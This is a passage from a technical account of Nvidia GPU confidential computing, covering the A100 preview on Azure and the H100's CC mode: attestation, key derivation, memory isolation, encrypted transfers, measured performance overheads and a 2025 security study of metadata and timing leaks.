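The CPU was probably not the obstacle, since the preview's servers used AMD's Zen 3 processors, the generation that introduced SEV-SNP, and Azure was already selling CVMs without GPUs by March 2023. Attaching a GPU to a CVM required changes to Microsoft's hypervisor and to Linux, which Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud were still presenting as new that month.

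Microsoft's first announcement overstated what the preview offered. *Microsoft and Nvidia to bring end-to-end protected GPUs to Azure*, an article in the trade publication Computing, quotes the original wording, in which Microsoft promised "confidential computing support in Ampere A100 GPUs" and better models "without compromising security or performance". Microsoft later replaced the first phrase with a reference to APM and the second with a promise of "an added layer of security". The revised text is closer to what Nvidia says APM could do, though it still refers to "hardware-protected VMs".

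Bosch, one of the organisations working with Microsoft, was training models for autonomous driving on recordings that contained faces and licence plates. European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Bosch mainly wanted to limit who could see the recordings, so a GPU that protected only the confidentiality of data was of some use to it.

Microsoft's announcements and the 2023 talk contain no figures for APM's speed. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud said that GPUs made training and inference 10 to 50 times as fast as on confidential CPUs, but this was a general comparison, not a measurement of APM's overhead. In *Announcing Azure confidential VMs with NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPUs in preview*, Microsoft quoted the software company SAP, which called its experience of the preview "excellent, both in terms of performance and engineering". A customer's endorsement in a vendor's announcement is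 weak evidence, and this one does not show how much SEC2 slowed transfers.

The preview was still limited and open for sign-ups a year after it began. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud reported strong interest from companies and research groups, along with feedback about the known limitations. The A100 version apparently never became generally available. On 15 November 2023, Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) invited customers to try virtual machines with H100s instead, this time with SEV-SNP protecting the CPU side.

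## The H100's confidential computing mode

On the A100, Nvidia could protect only the confidentiality of data. The H100's confidential computing (CC) mode protects the confidentiality and integrity of both data and code, using circuits that the A100 lacked.

The H100 cannot provide this protection alone. The user's program and the GPU driver run in a CVM on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP or an Intel processor with TDX, and the host assigns the GPU to that CVM. All data moving between the CVM's private memory and the GPU's protected memory travels over a path that the host controls.

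### Choosing a mode and resetting the GPU

A control bit in the card's EEPROM, a small memory that keeps its contents without power, turns CC mode on or off. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes three modes:

| Mode | Firewalls and encryption | Performance counters |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Inactive | Available |
| On | Active | Disabled |
| DevTools | Active, except on the paths that developer tools need | Available |

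In CC mode, the hardware disables all performance counters, which record what it does while a kernel runs. Developers use these counters to find bottlenecks, but CC mode disables them because an attacker could use the same counts to infer what a program is doing. Hunt and colleagues had learned something about encrypted images from kernels' running times alone, and detailed counts would probably reveal more.

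DevTools mode exists so that developers can profile programs that use encrypted transfers. Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about how much protection it keeps. Nertney says it keeps nearly all of it, but *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* describes the mode as having "security protections disabled". A GPU in DevTools mode fails attestation, so in practice the mode is suitable only for test data.

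The untrusted host sets the mode, either over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely. A host would gain little by secretly leaving CC mode off, because any user who checked the attestation report would see that it was off.

The new mode takes effect at the next function-level reset, which restarts the GPU without restarting the server. An attacker might try to reset the GPU during a job and read whatever remained in its memory. To prevent this, the GPU locks its memory during the reset until firmware has overwritten it. The firmware also clears the registers and on-chip memory and sets up the firewalls before it enables PCIe. The host triggers the same reset when a customer leaves, so the next customer gets a clean GPU.

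### Secure boot and the root of trust

The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, which keeps out an attacker's own firmware. This is called secure boot. The GPU also records a hash of what it loads, known as measured boot, so the user can detect firmware that has a valid signature but is out of date or otherwise unexpected.

In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one of the company's engineers gives the order in which the components start:

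1. An external security chip, on boards that have one.
2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a microcontroller on the GPU chip that starts from permanent code.
3. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources and agrees on encryption keys with the driver.
4. SEC2, the security microcontroller that the A100 also had.

The external chip and the FSP's permanent code both check the FSP's firmware. Nvidia advertises the on-chip root of trust as a new feature of the H100, but the engineer considers the external chip more fundamental because it starts first and controls the flash memory that holds the firmware. If an attacker replaced the external chip, the FSP's permanent code would still check the firmware.

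The GSP's firmware comes with the GPU driver, so Nvidia can update it without rewriting the card's flash memory. It therefore has to pass through memory that the host can alter. Gu and colleagues traced how the driver loads it:

1. The driver puts two files, a small loader and the main firmware, in unprotected host memory.
2. It sends the FSP the loader's address, hash and signature.
3. The FSP copies the loader, verifies the signature and starts it.
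4. The loader copies the main firmware into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it on the GSP.

If the host changes either file, verification fails and the GPU does not run it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver for the A100's generation had to extract code from the VBIOS, the card's start-up firmware, and coordinate two microcontrollers through several stages. On the H100, one message to the FSP starts the process.

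Nvidia has not published exactly how these processors divide the work. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia and Microsoft said that the FSP sets up CC mode and performs attestation, but in Nvidia's patents SEC2 does both. The engineer on the forum says that a part of the GSP signs attestation messages. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference between the FSP and SEC2 does not matter for security because users have to trust both. That is true for a user deciding whether to trust the whole chip, but a researcher assessing a flaw in one processor would need to know what that processor does.

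### One session and 44 keys

When the driver loads in the CVM, it opens a session with the GSP using SPDM, the same standard that the A100 version used. A Diffie–Hellman exchange gives the two sides a master secret. From the key table that Gu and colleagues compiled, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from this secret:

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | The driver's requests and the GSP's replies, small memory transfers, reports of memory faults |
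| SEC2 | 6 | Data and commands sent to SEC2, including commands to wipe memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Data copied between the CVM and the GPU |

The copy engines need 32 keys because each of the eight logical engines has separate keys for the two directions and for two levels of privilege. The user's program uses one set of keys, and the driver in the CVM's operating system uses another.

The GPU allows only one session per reset. The Nvidia driver normally shuts the device down when no program is using it. In CC mode, this would destroy the keys, and the GPU would have to reset and wipe its memory before it could establish new ones. Nvidia therefore tells customers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

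### Attestation

Before sending any secrets, the user needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and in the expected state.

At manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key, called the identity key, into each H100's fuses. Nertney says that Nvidia keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private one, a claim customers cannot check. At each full reset, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. Changing the firmware therefore changes the attestation key, as on Graphcore's experimental processor. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and three more certificates link the identity key to Nvidia's root certificate.

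A verifier, which is a program that checks this evidence for the user, then takes these steps:

1. It generates a random number for the GPU to include in its report, so that the host cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
2. It collects the five certificates. Some of them come from the driver, which could be compromised, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy before checking the signatures.
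3. It asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It checks the signature on the GPU's report.
5. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads the matching reference values, which Nvidia publishes with each release. Each file of reference values has its own signature and certificates to check.
6. It compares the measurements in the report with the reference values.

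There are two reference files because Nvidia releases drivers and VBIOS versions separately.

The report has room for 64 measurements, which the GPU keeps in dedicated hardware. Firmware can extend a measurement but cannot overwrite it. In the usual form of this operation, a slot that holds *M* and receives a new measurement *m* changes to

*M*′ = *H*(*M* ∥ *m*),

where *H* is a hash function and ∥ joins two strings. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so firmware that loads later cannot remove the record of what loaded earlier.

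The GPU measures only selected registers. Nvidia's engineers judged it impractical to measure every register and all the memory, because there is too much state and they would have to work out the correct value of all of it for every release. They chose registers that matter most for security and show that the GPU has finished configuring CC mode. The GPU also records security events, errors and the user's policy settings. These have no single correct value, so the CVM has to judge them itself. A passing report shows that the GPU loaded the expected firmware and that the chosen registers have the expected values, but it would not reveal a change elsewhere.

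Nvidia's term "driver measurements" is misleading. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports loading a modified kernel driver and finding that attestation still passed. According to the reply, these measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and Nvidia's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. A malicious driver could leak the session keys, so the user has to verify the driver through the CVM's own attestation.

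The user also needs to know that the CPU's report and the GPU's report describe the same system. Otherwise, a host could combine a good report from one GPU with a CVM attached to another. Fournet shows that on Azure, the number the GPU includes in its report contains a digest of the CVM's report. The CVM then records the GPU's report in its virtual security chip, whose signed statement covers both reports.

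### Local and remote verifiers

One of Nvidia's two ways to run these checks is the local verifier, an open-source program inside the CVM. By default, it lets applications use the GPU only after attestation succeeds. It still contacts Nvidia for reference values and revocation checks. Because the CVM has to trust the verifier, the CVM's own attestation should cover it. An organisation with no internet connection can store Nvidia's data locally, but might then accept a GPU that Nvidia has since revoked.

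The remote verifier is an Nvidia-run service that checks the report and returns a signed token with an expiry time. The user, or a company about to release a decryption key, can check this token without running the verification software. The service stores each random number for 24 hours, and the same server rejects a second request that uses it. Nvidia expects the remote service to scale better as it adds more types of GPU.

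Local and remote verification both depend on Nvidia, which makes the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. Running the verifier locally protects the user against a dishonest verification service but not against a dishonest manufacturer.

After a successful check, the verifier or the user sets the GPU to a ready state. Until then, the driver blocks CUDA programs. This setting prevents accidents more than attacks, because a user can set it without checking anything.

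### Isolating the GPU's memory

In CC mode, most of the H100's HBM belongs to the compute protected region (CPR). According to Fournet, the small remainder holds encrypted commands, encrypted signals that work has finished, and buffers for exchanging data with other GPUs.

A firewall on the PCIe connection keeps the host out of the CPR, and another on the NVLink connection keeps out other GPUs. The GPU also restricts its own engines. A compute engine with access to the CPR triggers a fault if it tries to write outside it. The same rule protected film frames and, later, data on the A100. Copy engines can move data out of the CPR because their hardware encrypts it first.

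The host normally controls the GPU through BAR0, a 16 MB window of MMIO addresses that maps to the GPU's control registers. The H100 adds a register filter, the BAR0 decoupler, which gives the host access to a limited set of these registers for tasks such as resetting the GPU and hides the rest.

Gu and colleagues tested the decoupler by reading the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads:

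| Result of the read | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The zeros make it hard for an attacker to tell a protected register from an unused address. But 1,042 reads still returned a value, and Nvidia has not documented what all of those registers do. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain them. Their scan only read from the window, so it does not show which registers the host can still change.

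An attacker could also use the management controller, which can normally read a GPU's performance counters and update its firmware. In CC mode, the H100 gives the controller no access to customer data and only basic information about the card's health. It also disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips.

### Encrypting what crosses the bus

The copy engines use AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. As on Graphcore's processor, each message has an authentication tag and an initialisation vector (IV), here 96 bits long. The sender and receiver each keep a counter for the IV and advance it after every message. The receiver decrypts using its own counter, so decryption fails if the host repeats, drops or reorders a message.

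A full 96-bit counter would allow 2⁹⁶ − 1 messages, enough to send a billion a second for about 2.5 trillion years. Yet Nvidia warned in its August 2025 release notes that an application can crash when it runs out of IVs, which suggests that only some of the 96 bits are used to count messages. Nvidia's software can avoid the problem by replacing the keys automatically when one H100 serves one CVM. Replacing keys also limits how much data an eavesdropper can collect under any one key.

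### Getting commands into the protected region

A GPU normally takes its commands from queues that the driver can write to. On the H100, most of these queues must be in the CPR, which even the trusted driver can't write to directly. Gu and colleagues worked out how the part of the driver that manages memory shared by the CPU and GPU works around this restriction.

The driver first puts a set of commands for SEC2 in unprotected memory. These commands contain no secrets, so the driver signs them without encrypting them. SEC2 checks the signature and runs the commands, which create 16 work launch channels inside the CPR, each with a partner channel.

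Each launch channel repeats two steps. First, a fixed command decrypts the next batch of instructions into the CPR. The channel then runs that batch, which decrypts the driver's actual commands and starts them on a copy engine. The partner channel moves the launch channel back to the first step, so after the initial set-up, the host's memory holds these commands only in encrypted form.

### Following one copy and one kernel launch

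Suppose a program in a CVM squares a 4 MB matrix *A* with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. It copies *A* to the GPU with `cudaMemcpy`, launches a multiplication kernel and copies the product *C* back. The kernel's code is already on the GPU because it crossed the bus when the program started.

1. *A* begins in the CVM's private memory. The program, the CUDA libraries and the CVM's operating system can read it. The CPU blocks the hypervisor from reading it.
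2. When the program calls `cudaMemcpy`, the CUDA software encrypts *A* on the CPU and writes the result to a bounce buffer in shared memory. The host can read the buffer but finds only encrypted data. It can still observe when the copy happens and roughly how large it is.
3. A copy engine fetches the contents of the buffer by DMA. Someone tapping the PCIe bus gets the same encrypted data as the host.
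4. The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts *A* and writes it to the CPR. *A* is now unencrypted in HBM. The GPU's engines can read it, but the firewalls block the host and other GPUs. An attacker who managed to probe the connections inside the GPU package could read it too.
5. The program launches the kernel. CUDA has to send the kernel's arguments, such as the address of *A*, and a description of how to arrange the threads. Nvidia says the driver encrypts and signs all command buffers before they cross the bus, so the host cannot read or change them.
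6. The GPU's cores run the unencrypted kernel on the unencrypted matrix and write *C* to the CPR. The same parties can read *C* as could read *A* in step 4.
7. The GPU reports that it has finished by writing an encrypted signal to shared memory. The host cannot read the signal's value.
8. A copy engine encrypts *C* with the key for the opposite direction and writes it to a bounce buffer. The host and the bus again carry only encrypted data.
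9. CUDA checks the tag and decrypts *C* into the CVM's private memory, where only software inside the CVM can read it.

If the host changes one bit of *A* in the bounce buffer, the check in step 4 fails and the copy ends in an error. The host can therefore stop the computation, but it cannot make the GPU work on an altered matrix. When the driver frees the GPU memory, SEC2 checks a signed command and then overwrites the memory with zeros.

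The steps for copying data are better established than the kernel launch. CUDA's main libraries are closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could observe which keys the libraries requested and when they called encryption functions, but not how they launched a kernel. The researchers offer the reasoned speculation that CUDA puts the encrypted arguments in shared memory, and that SEC2 or a similar engine fetches and decrypts them inside the CPR.

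Nearly all the extra work in confidential computing mode happens outside the GPU's cores. Nvidia's early figure for encryption on the CPU was about 4 GB/s. At that rate, encrypting a 4 MB matrix takes about a millisecond, while the matrix multiplication itself runs at normal speed.

### Threat model

The attacker may control the host's operating system, hypervisor and firmware. Gu and colleagues add that the attacker can flash the GPU's VBIOS, move the GPU from one CVM to another, or physically remove it from the server. The attacker can also tap or alter traffic on the PCIe bus.

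Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list the attacks that CC mode should resist:

- software attacks
- basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe bus or the CPU's memory
- attempts to return to older software
- attacks on the cryptography
- replays of old data or messages.

They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Nvidia's blog post on the H100 lists "physical attacks" without the important qualifier "basic".

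**Unencrypted HBM.** Nvidia leaves the GPU's memory (HBM) unencrypted for speed and, like Graviton's designers, relies on the GPU package to keep attackers out. Gu and colleagues agree that opening the package to probe it would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. The package protects well against a dishonest technician, but less well against a well-funded laboratory that can afford to ruin several cards.

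The trusted computing base includes the GPU and its firmware, the CPU's TEE, and the driver and operating system inside the CVM. An attacker who breaks into the CVM gets the session keys and the unencrypted data, so the GPU's protections no longer help. Researchers have found several flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, so this is a practical concern. Customers need to keep both the CPU's and the GPU's firmware up to date.

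The host can always deny service by disconnecting the GPU or cutting its power. This ends the job without exposing its data, because the GPU loses the keys when it resets, and the firmware wipes the memory before anyone else can use it.

Disabling the performance counters closes one side channel. Nvidia also says that encrypting commands and signals "prevents side-channel attacks on the user data". That claim is too broad, because encryption hides what a message contains but not when it crosses the bus, and Telekine's attack needed only the timing of kernels.

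### What programmers lose

Nvidia wanted existing CUDA programs to run unchanged, and many do. Most exceptions arise because the GPU can no longer read a program's memory directly.

On an ordinary system, a program can call `cudaHostRegister` to pin host memory it has already allocated, which fixes the memory in place so that the GPU can access it by DMA. In a CVM that memory is private, so the GPU cannot reach it and the function returns an error.

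In CC mode, programs can still allocate pinned memory with `cudaHostAlloc` or `cudaMallocHost`, but they lose its main advantage, fast transfers. The driver treats this memory as managed memory, whose pages it moves between the CPU and the GPU as each needs them. It has to encrypt each page it moves and send it through a bounce buffer.

In its operations guide, Nvidia (2025) lists other limits that applied two years after the first release:

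| Feature | What it normally does | In CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| `cudaEventElapsedTime` | Times work on the GPU | Inaccurate |
| GPUDirect RDMA | Lets other devices, such as network cards, access GPU memory directly | Unsupported |
| Multi-Instance GPU | Splits one GPU into isolated parts | Unsupported |
| Multi-Process Service | Lets several processes share a GPU efficiently | Unsupported |
| OpenGL and Direct3D links | Share data with graphics software | Unsupported |
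| Programmatic dependent launch | Overlaps one kernel with the next | Runs, but without the expected overlap |

Copies to and from CUDA arrays, a memory layout often used for images, also fail. The August 2025 release notes list 11 Nvidia sample programs that are expected to fail in CC mode, many of which use these arrays. According to the notes, Nvidia's library of image and signal processing functions might not work either, because it uses pinned memory. Language models rarely need graphics features, so these limits will probably affect a company that runs one less than a company that processes images.

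CC mode's lack of support for Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one GPU into several, affects cost as well as programming. A customer with a small confidential job has to rent a whole H100. In 2023, Nertney had written that every H100 would support CC mode for part of a GPU, a whole GPU or several GPUs.

### Using several H100s

The standard CC mode still allowed only one GPU per CVM in August 2025. Nertney had described a way for several GPUs to exchange data securely over NVLink. The sending GPU would encrypt the data and put it in unprotected GPU memory, and the receiving GPU would copy it and decrypt it into its own CPR.

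For large jobs, Nvidia instead offers a separate mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to a single CVM. This mode still encrypts data on the PCIe bus but not on NVLink. Nvidia says in *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* that it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

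No other customer shares the eight GPUs, so the unencrypted links do not expose data to another CVM, but anyone who can tap the connections inside the server can read it. Data on these links is therefore less protected than PCIe traffic is in CC mode. Protected PCIe also lacks automatic key replacement, so the customer has to shut down the CVM and start it again to get new keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, encrypts NVLink traffic too.

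## Independent tests of the H100's speed and security

Independent tests with language models have found that the H100's CC mode reduces throughput by anywhere from almost nothing to about 40%. The loss depends mainly on how often a program communicates with the GPU and how much data it moves. The protection should slow computation on the GPU very little, because the cores work on unencrypted data in HBM.

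### Language models under load

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a July 2026 benchmark of two language models, run with and without confidential computing on a Google Cloud machine with one 80 GB H100 and 26 virtual CPUs. The models were Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion but uses only some of them for each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes).

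The first test sent 10 requests a second to Mistral and 5 a second to Qwen. These are the averages:

| Measure | Mistral, CC off | Mistral, CC on | Qwen, CC off | Qwen, CC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token (seconds) | 280 | 341 | 395 | 504 |
| Time to complete a request (seconds) | 315 | 381 | 415 | 527 |
| Total output (tokens per second) | 1,459 | 1,239 | 994 | 820 |

Requests took 21% longer for Mistral and 27% longer for Qwen. Qwen's median time to first token rose by almost 30%. Total output fell by 15% for Mistral and 17% for Qwen. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower output instead of the higher one.

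The server was overloaded even without CC mode, since the first token took almost five minutes to arrive. The published speeds imply about 1,000 tokens per answer, so the GPU completed about 1.5 Mistral requests a second while receiving 10. Most of the measured latency was therefore time spent queueing, which increases whenever the server slows down. CC mode lengthened the time between the first and last tokens by only about 15% for both models. With enough GPUs, a service's users would probably notice a smaller delay than the headline figures.

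The second test kept a fixed number of requests in progress. With 100 at once, Mistral completed 1.32 requests a second in CC mode and 1.54 without it. Qwen's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in CC mode, when it completed 0.84 a second, and at 40 without it, when it completed 1.01.

Measurements taken near a server's capacity limit can be misleading. At 32 requests, Qwen's median time to first token was 20.8 seconds with CC mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the confidential server was full. At 40 and 50 requests, the difference was 9.7%. Mistral produced its first token about 20% sooner in CC mode at two of the lower loads, though its throughput was still lower than without CC mode.

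Wang, Waqas and Smith suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point. They did not profile the GPU or its transfers, so they could not trace the slowdown to a particular step. They also ran the virtual machine with Secure Boot off, so they measured speed on a system that was not fully secured.

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a smaller loss on H100s, 4 to 8% of throughput, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. They also ran Llama 2 models entirely on Intel CPUs, where TDX added 3 to 7% to the overhead of an ordinary virtual machine. The CVM may therefore account for part of the slowdown in GPU tests too. They found that a CPU TEE could sometimes serve a model more cheaply than a confidential H100.

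An earlier benchmark gave the most favourable results. In September 2024, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, tested a 94 GB H100 NVL with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The prompts came from a collection of real chatbot conversations. CC mode changed the results as follows:

| Model | Tokens per second, one request at a time | Requests per second, full load | Time to first token |
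|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | −6.9% | −3.2% | +19.0% |
| Phi-3, 14 billion | −4.6% | −2.3% | +18.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion, 4-bit weights | +0.1% | +0.4% | −0.4% |

The 19% increase in the first row is only 4.6 milliseconds, from 24.2 to 28.8. The largest model showed no measurable overhead, but it ran unusually slowly, at about 2.5 tokens a second. Its 4-bit weights occupy about 35 GB, and the card can read them all from memory more than 100 times a second. The software was therefore far from the hardware's limit, and the GPU spent so long on each token that small delays elsewhere made no difference. A faster 70-billion-parameter service could have a larger percentage overhead.

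### Why the results differ

To find the causes, Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, timed the separate steps of GPU programs. They used an H100 NVL and Intel processors with TDX. They model a program's running time as

*P* = (1 − *α*)*T*<sub>copy</sub> + Σ(*L* + *W*<sub>L</sub>) + Σ(1 − *β*)(*K* + *W*<sub>K</sub>) + *T*<sub>other</sub>.

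*T*<sub>copy</sub> is the time spent copying data. For each kernel, *L* is the time to launch it, *W*<sub>L</sub> the wait before the next launch, *K* the time the kernel runs and *W*<sub>K</sub> its wait in the GPU's queue. *T*<sub>other</sub> covers tasks such as allocating memory. The fractions *α* and *β* describe how much of the copying and kernel time overlaps with other work and so adds nothing to the total.

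CC mode affected these parts very differently:

| Step | Average time in CC mode, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Running a kernel on data already in HBM | 1.005 times |
| Launching a kernel | 1.42 times |
| Waiting between launches | 1.43 times |
| Waiting in the GPU's queue | 2.32 times |
| Allocating GPU memory | 5.67 times |
| Copying data | 5.80 times |
| Freeing GPU memory | 10.54 times |

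Launches slow down because the driver runs inside a CVM. To reach the GPU, it has to go through Intel's TDX software and the hypervisor, and each switch takes time. The driver may also have to create a bounce buffer and convert private memory into shared memory.

Slower launches add little to a program's total time if its kernels run for long enough. Suppose that a launch takes 5 microseconds normally and 7.1 in CC mode, and that a program launches 1,000 kernels. If each kernel runs for 100 microseconds, the driver can prepare the next launch while the current kernel runs, and the total stays close to 100 milliseconds in either mode. If each runs for 2 microseconds, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for launches, and CC mode raises the total from about 5 milliseconds to 7.1.

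Batch size matters for the same reason. Yang and colleagues trained six image-recognition networks on small pictures. With 64 images per batch, CC mode reduced throughput by 24% on average and by 36% at worst. With 1,024 images, the average loss fell to 7.3% because each launch gave the GPU more work. Graviton's and HIX's overheads had also depended on the ratio of computation to communication.

Developers can merge kernels to reduce the number of launches, but merging all of them did not give the best result. The first launch of a new kernel was much slower than later ones, and merging many kernels into one made that first launch even slower.

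Kernels run at full speed only if their data is already in GPU memory. In CC mode, a kernel that uses managed memory may have to wait for encrypted pages from the host. These kernels took on average 189 times as long as ordinary kernels with CC mode off. With CC mode off, kernels that used managed memory took only 5.3 times as long as ordinary ones. Few language-model services fetch data this way, but a scientific program that does could become too slow to use.

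Yang and colleagues took these measurements in DevTools mode, because full CC mode turns off the performance counters, and they fixed the CPU's clock at 2.1 GHz. Exact times on a production server could differ, but the difference between kernels and copies is far too large for either choice to explain.

### Loading 40 GB of weights

Nvidia's 2023 figure for encrypted transfers was about 4 GB/s. Loading a model with 40 GB of weights at that rate takes

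40 GB ÷ 4 GB/s = 10 seconds.

The PCIe connection can in theory carry about 64 GB/s in each direction, so the same transfer could take 0.6 seconds without encryption. The extra 9.4 seconds hardly matter to a service that loads a model once and runs it for a week. A prompt of a thousand tokens, stored as four-byte numbers, occupies only 4 KB, which takes a microsecond to encrypt. For steady chatbot traffic, the fixed delay of each copy and launch therefore matters more than the transfer rate.

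The best rate Yang and colleagues measured was 3.03 GB/s, at which 40 GB takes 13.2 seconds. One CPU core could encrypt 3.36 GB/s with AES-GCM, so the CPU was the bottleneck. Copying the encrypted data into the bounce buffer probably explains the difference between these two rates. A CPU running above 2.1 GHz should encrypt faster, so this result is roughly consistent with Nvidia's. Using only the part of the cipher that detects tampering would have allowed up to 8.9 GB/s but sent the data across the bus unencrypted.

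Later software does not appear to have raised the transfer rate. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes still describe a bounce buffer for the H100 and list no increase in transfer speed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs have the same bottleneck. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that a Blackwell B300 in CC mode multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed but lost 13 to 27% of its throughput when serving language models. Running several encrypted transfers at once did not help. Restoring a conversation's saved intermediate results to the GPU could take more than twice as long.

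The transfer rate matters most when a GPU has to keep changing models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one 80 GB H100 with requests for three models of 16, 17 and 27 GB, but let it hold only one at a time. At 4 GB/s, encrypting the models would take 4.0, 4.3 and 6.7 seconds per load. The researchers ran 20-minute tests with several traffic patterns and rules for grouping requests.

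CC mode reduced throughput by 31 to 41% and increased latency by 25 to 43%. When customers required an answer within 40 seconds, the GPU met the deadline for about 50% of requests in CC mode and 70% without it. With 80 seconds allowed, both figures exceeded 90%. Processing smaller batches more frequently gave the lowest latency. CC mode caused a much larger slowdown here than in the other H100 tests because the GPU repeatedly had to stop and load weights. An operator could avoid most of this slowdown by giving each popular model its own GPU, which would cost more.

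### The 2025 security study

In July 2025, more than a year after CC mode became generally available, Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University published a security study of the H100, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. They worked out how the largely closed system operates from experiments, source code, patents and talks.

Nvidia's kernel drivers were the only open-source part of the system. The researchers added code to record what these drivers sent to the GPU. CUDA calls a public encryption library, so they replaced that library with a modified copy that logged each operation. They also examined shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile cloud operator could.

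The reconstruction covers three subjects: the architecture, meaning which processors in the GPU do which jobs; the boot process, which establishes trust in them; and data transfer across the PCIe bus. The first two largely matched Nvidia's descriptions, apart from some uncertainty about which processor does what. The weaknesses were mainly in data transfer, where Gu and colleagues examined six paths:

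| Path | Protection | What the host can still observe |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's requests to the GSP and its replies | Encrypted contents | Message headers and positions in the queue |
| Small memory transfers through the GSP | Encrypted contents | How long each transfer takes |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | When the GPU adds a report |
| Commands that manage shared CPU and GPU memory | Encryption for most, signatures for the set-up commands | The set-up commands and their progress |
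| Commands to wipe memory | Signatures | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA copies and kernel launches | Encrypted copies | Unknown for launches, which closed code handles |

The researchers did not obtain any customer's prompts, data or model weights from these observations. Gu and colleagues later summed up the result as "GPU-CC secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

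The driver encrypts its requests to the GSP but leaves their headers readable. When a request is long enough to occupy several places in the queue, the host can guess its type from its length with high accuracy. The researchers also timed 4,394 small transfers between the driver and the GSP. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing can reveal size. These are management messages, not the bulk copies that carry a model's data, so the practical value of the leak is uncertain.

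The host can also alter some of the unprotected fields. It could, for example, point SEC2 at a different set of commands, but SEC2 would reject any without a valid signature. In 2025, Gu and colleagues treated this as denial of service, which Nvidia excludes from its threat model. But in the version they presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, they argue that the exposed fields weaken confidentiality, and that a host might partly undermine integrity by making the GPU skip, repeat or reorder requests. They describe this as a risk and do not demonstrate a wrong result.

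The findings conflict with some of Nvidia's broader claims. Nvidia says that the driver encrypts and signs all command buffers, but the study found set-up and memory-wiping commands that the driver signs but does not encrypt. Readable headers and variable timing also weaken Nvidia's claim that encrypting commands and signals prevents side-channel attacks. The tests did not contradict its narrower claim that the host cannot read the data itself.

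Gu and colleagues recommended encrypting the queue information as well as the messages. They suggested addressing the timing leak by making every request take the same time or by adding random delays. They reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team, but neither version of the paper records a reply. Nvidia had already given memory-wiping commands their own signing key, instead of reusing another one as earlier drivers did. It had also created a matching encryption key, but the driver did not use it. The 2026 version lists the same exposures as the first and adds that driver 590 still sends all data through the bounce buffer.

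The CVM that holds the GPU's session keys also relies on the CPU's memory, which Yang and colleagues treat as open to physical attack.

### What a user can check

A user can confirm some of Nvidia's claims without Nvidia's help. The kernel driver's source code shows how the driver establishes keys and encrypts messages. Someone who controls a test server can check from the hypervisor whether the bounce buffer contains readable data.

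The firmware on the FSP, GSP and SEC2 is closed-source, as is the part of CUDA that launches kernels. Attestation does not show that the approved firmware has no mistakes or hidden functions, and users have no source code from which to reproduce its hash. Gu and colleagues could not determine how SEC2 receives its firmware or how Nvidia updates it.

Nvidia warns in an advisory that some genuine GPUs of the H100's generation fail attestation after a memory repair. The repair permanently turns off a faulty memory channel by changing fuses on the chip, which also changes the attestation measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change and report a mismatch. Nvidia says these failures are not a security vulnerability, but a user cannot independently tell a repaired card from one that someone has tampered with, and needs Nvidia's explanation and a newer driver.

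How much the closed firmware matters depends on whom the user distrusts. A hospital that trusts Nvidia but not its cloud provider mainly has to worry about accidental flaws that outsiders cannot easily find. A government might fear that Nvidia would include a hidden function, or that another state would compel it to. Attestation offers little reassurance against this because it relies on Nvidia too. If Nvidia published the firmware's source code and a way to rebuild the exact files that the GPU loads, outsiders could look for both problems, though they would still have to trust the chip itself.

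## What changed between the prototypes and the H100

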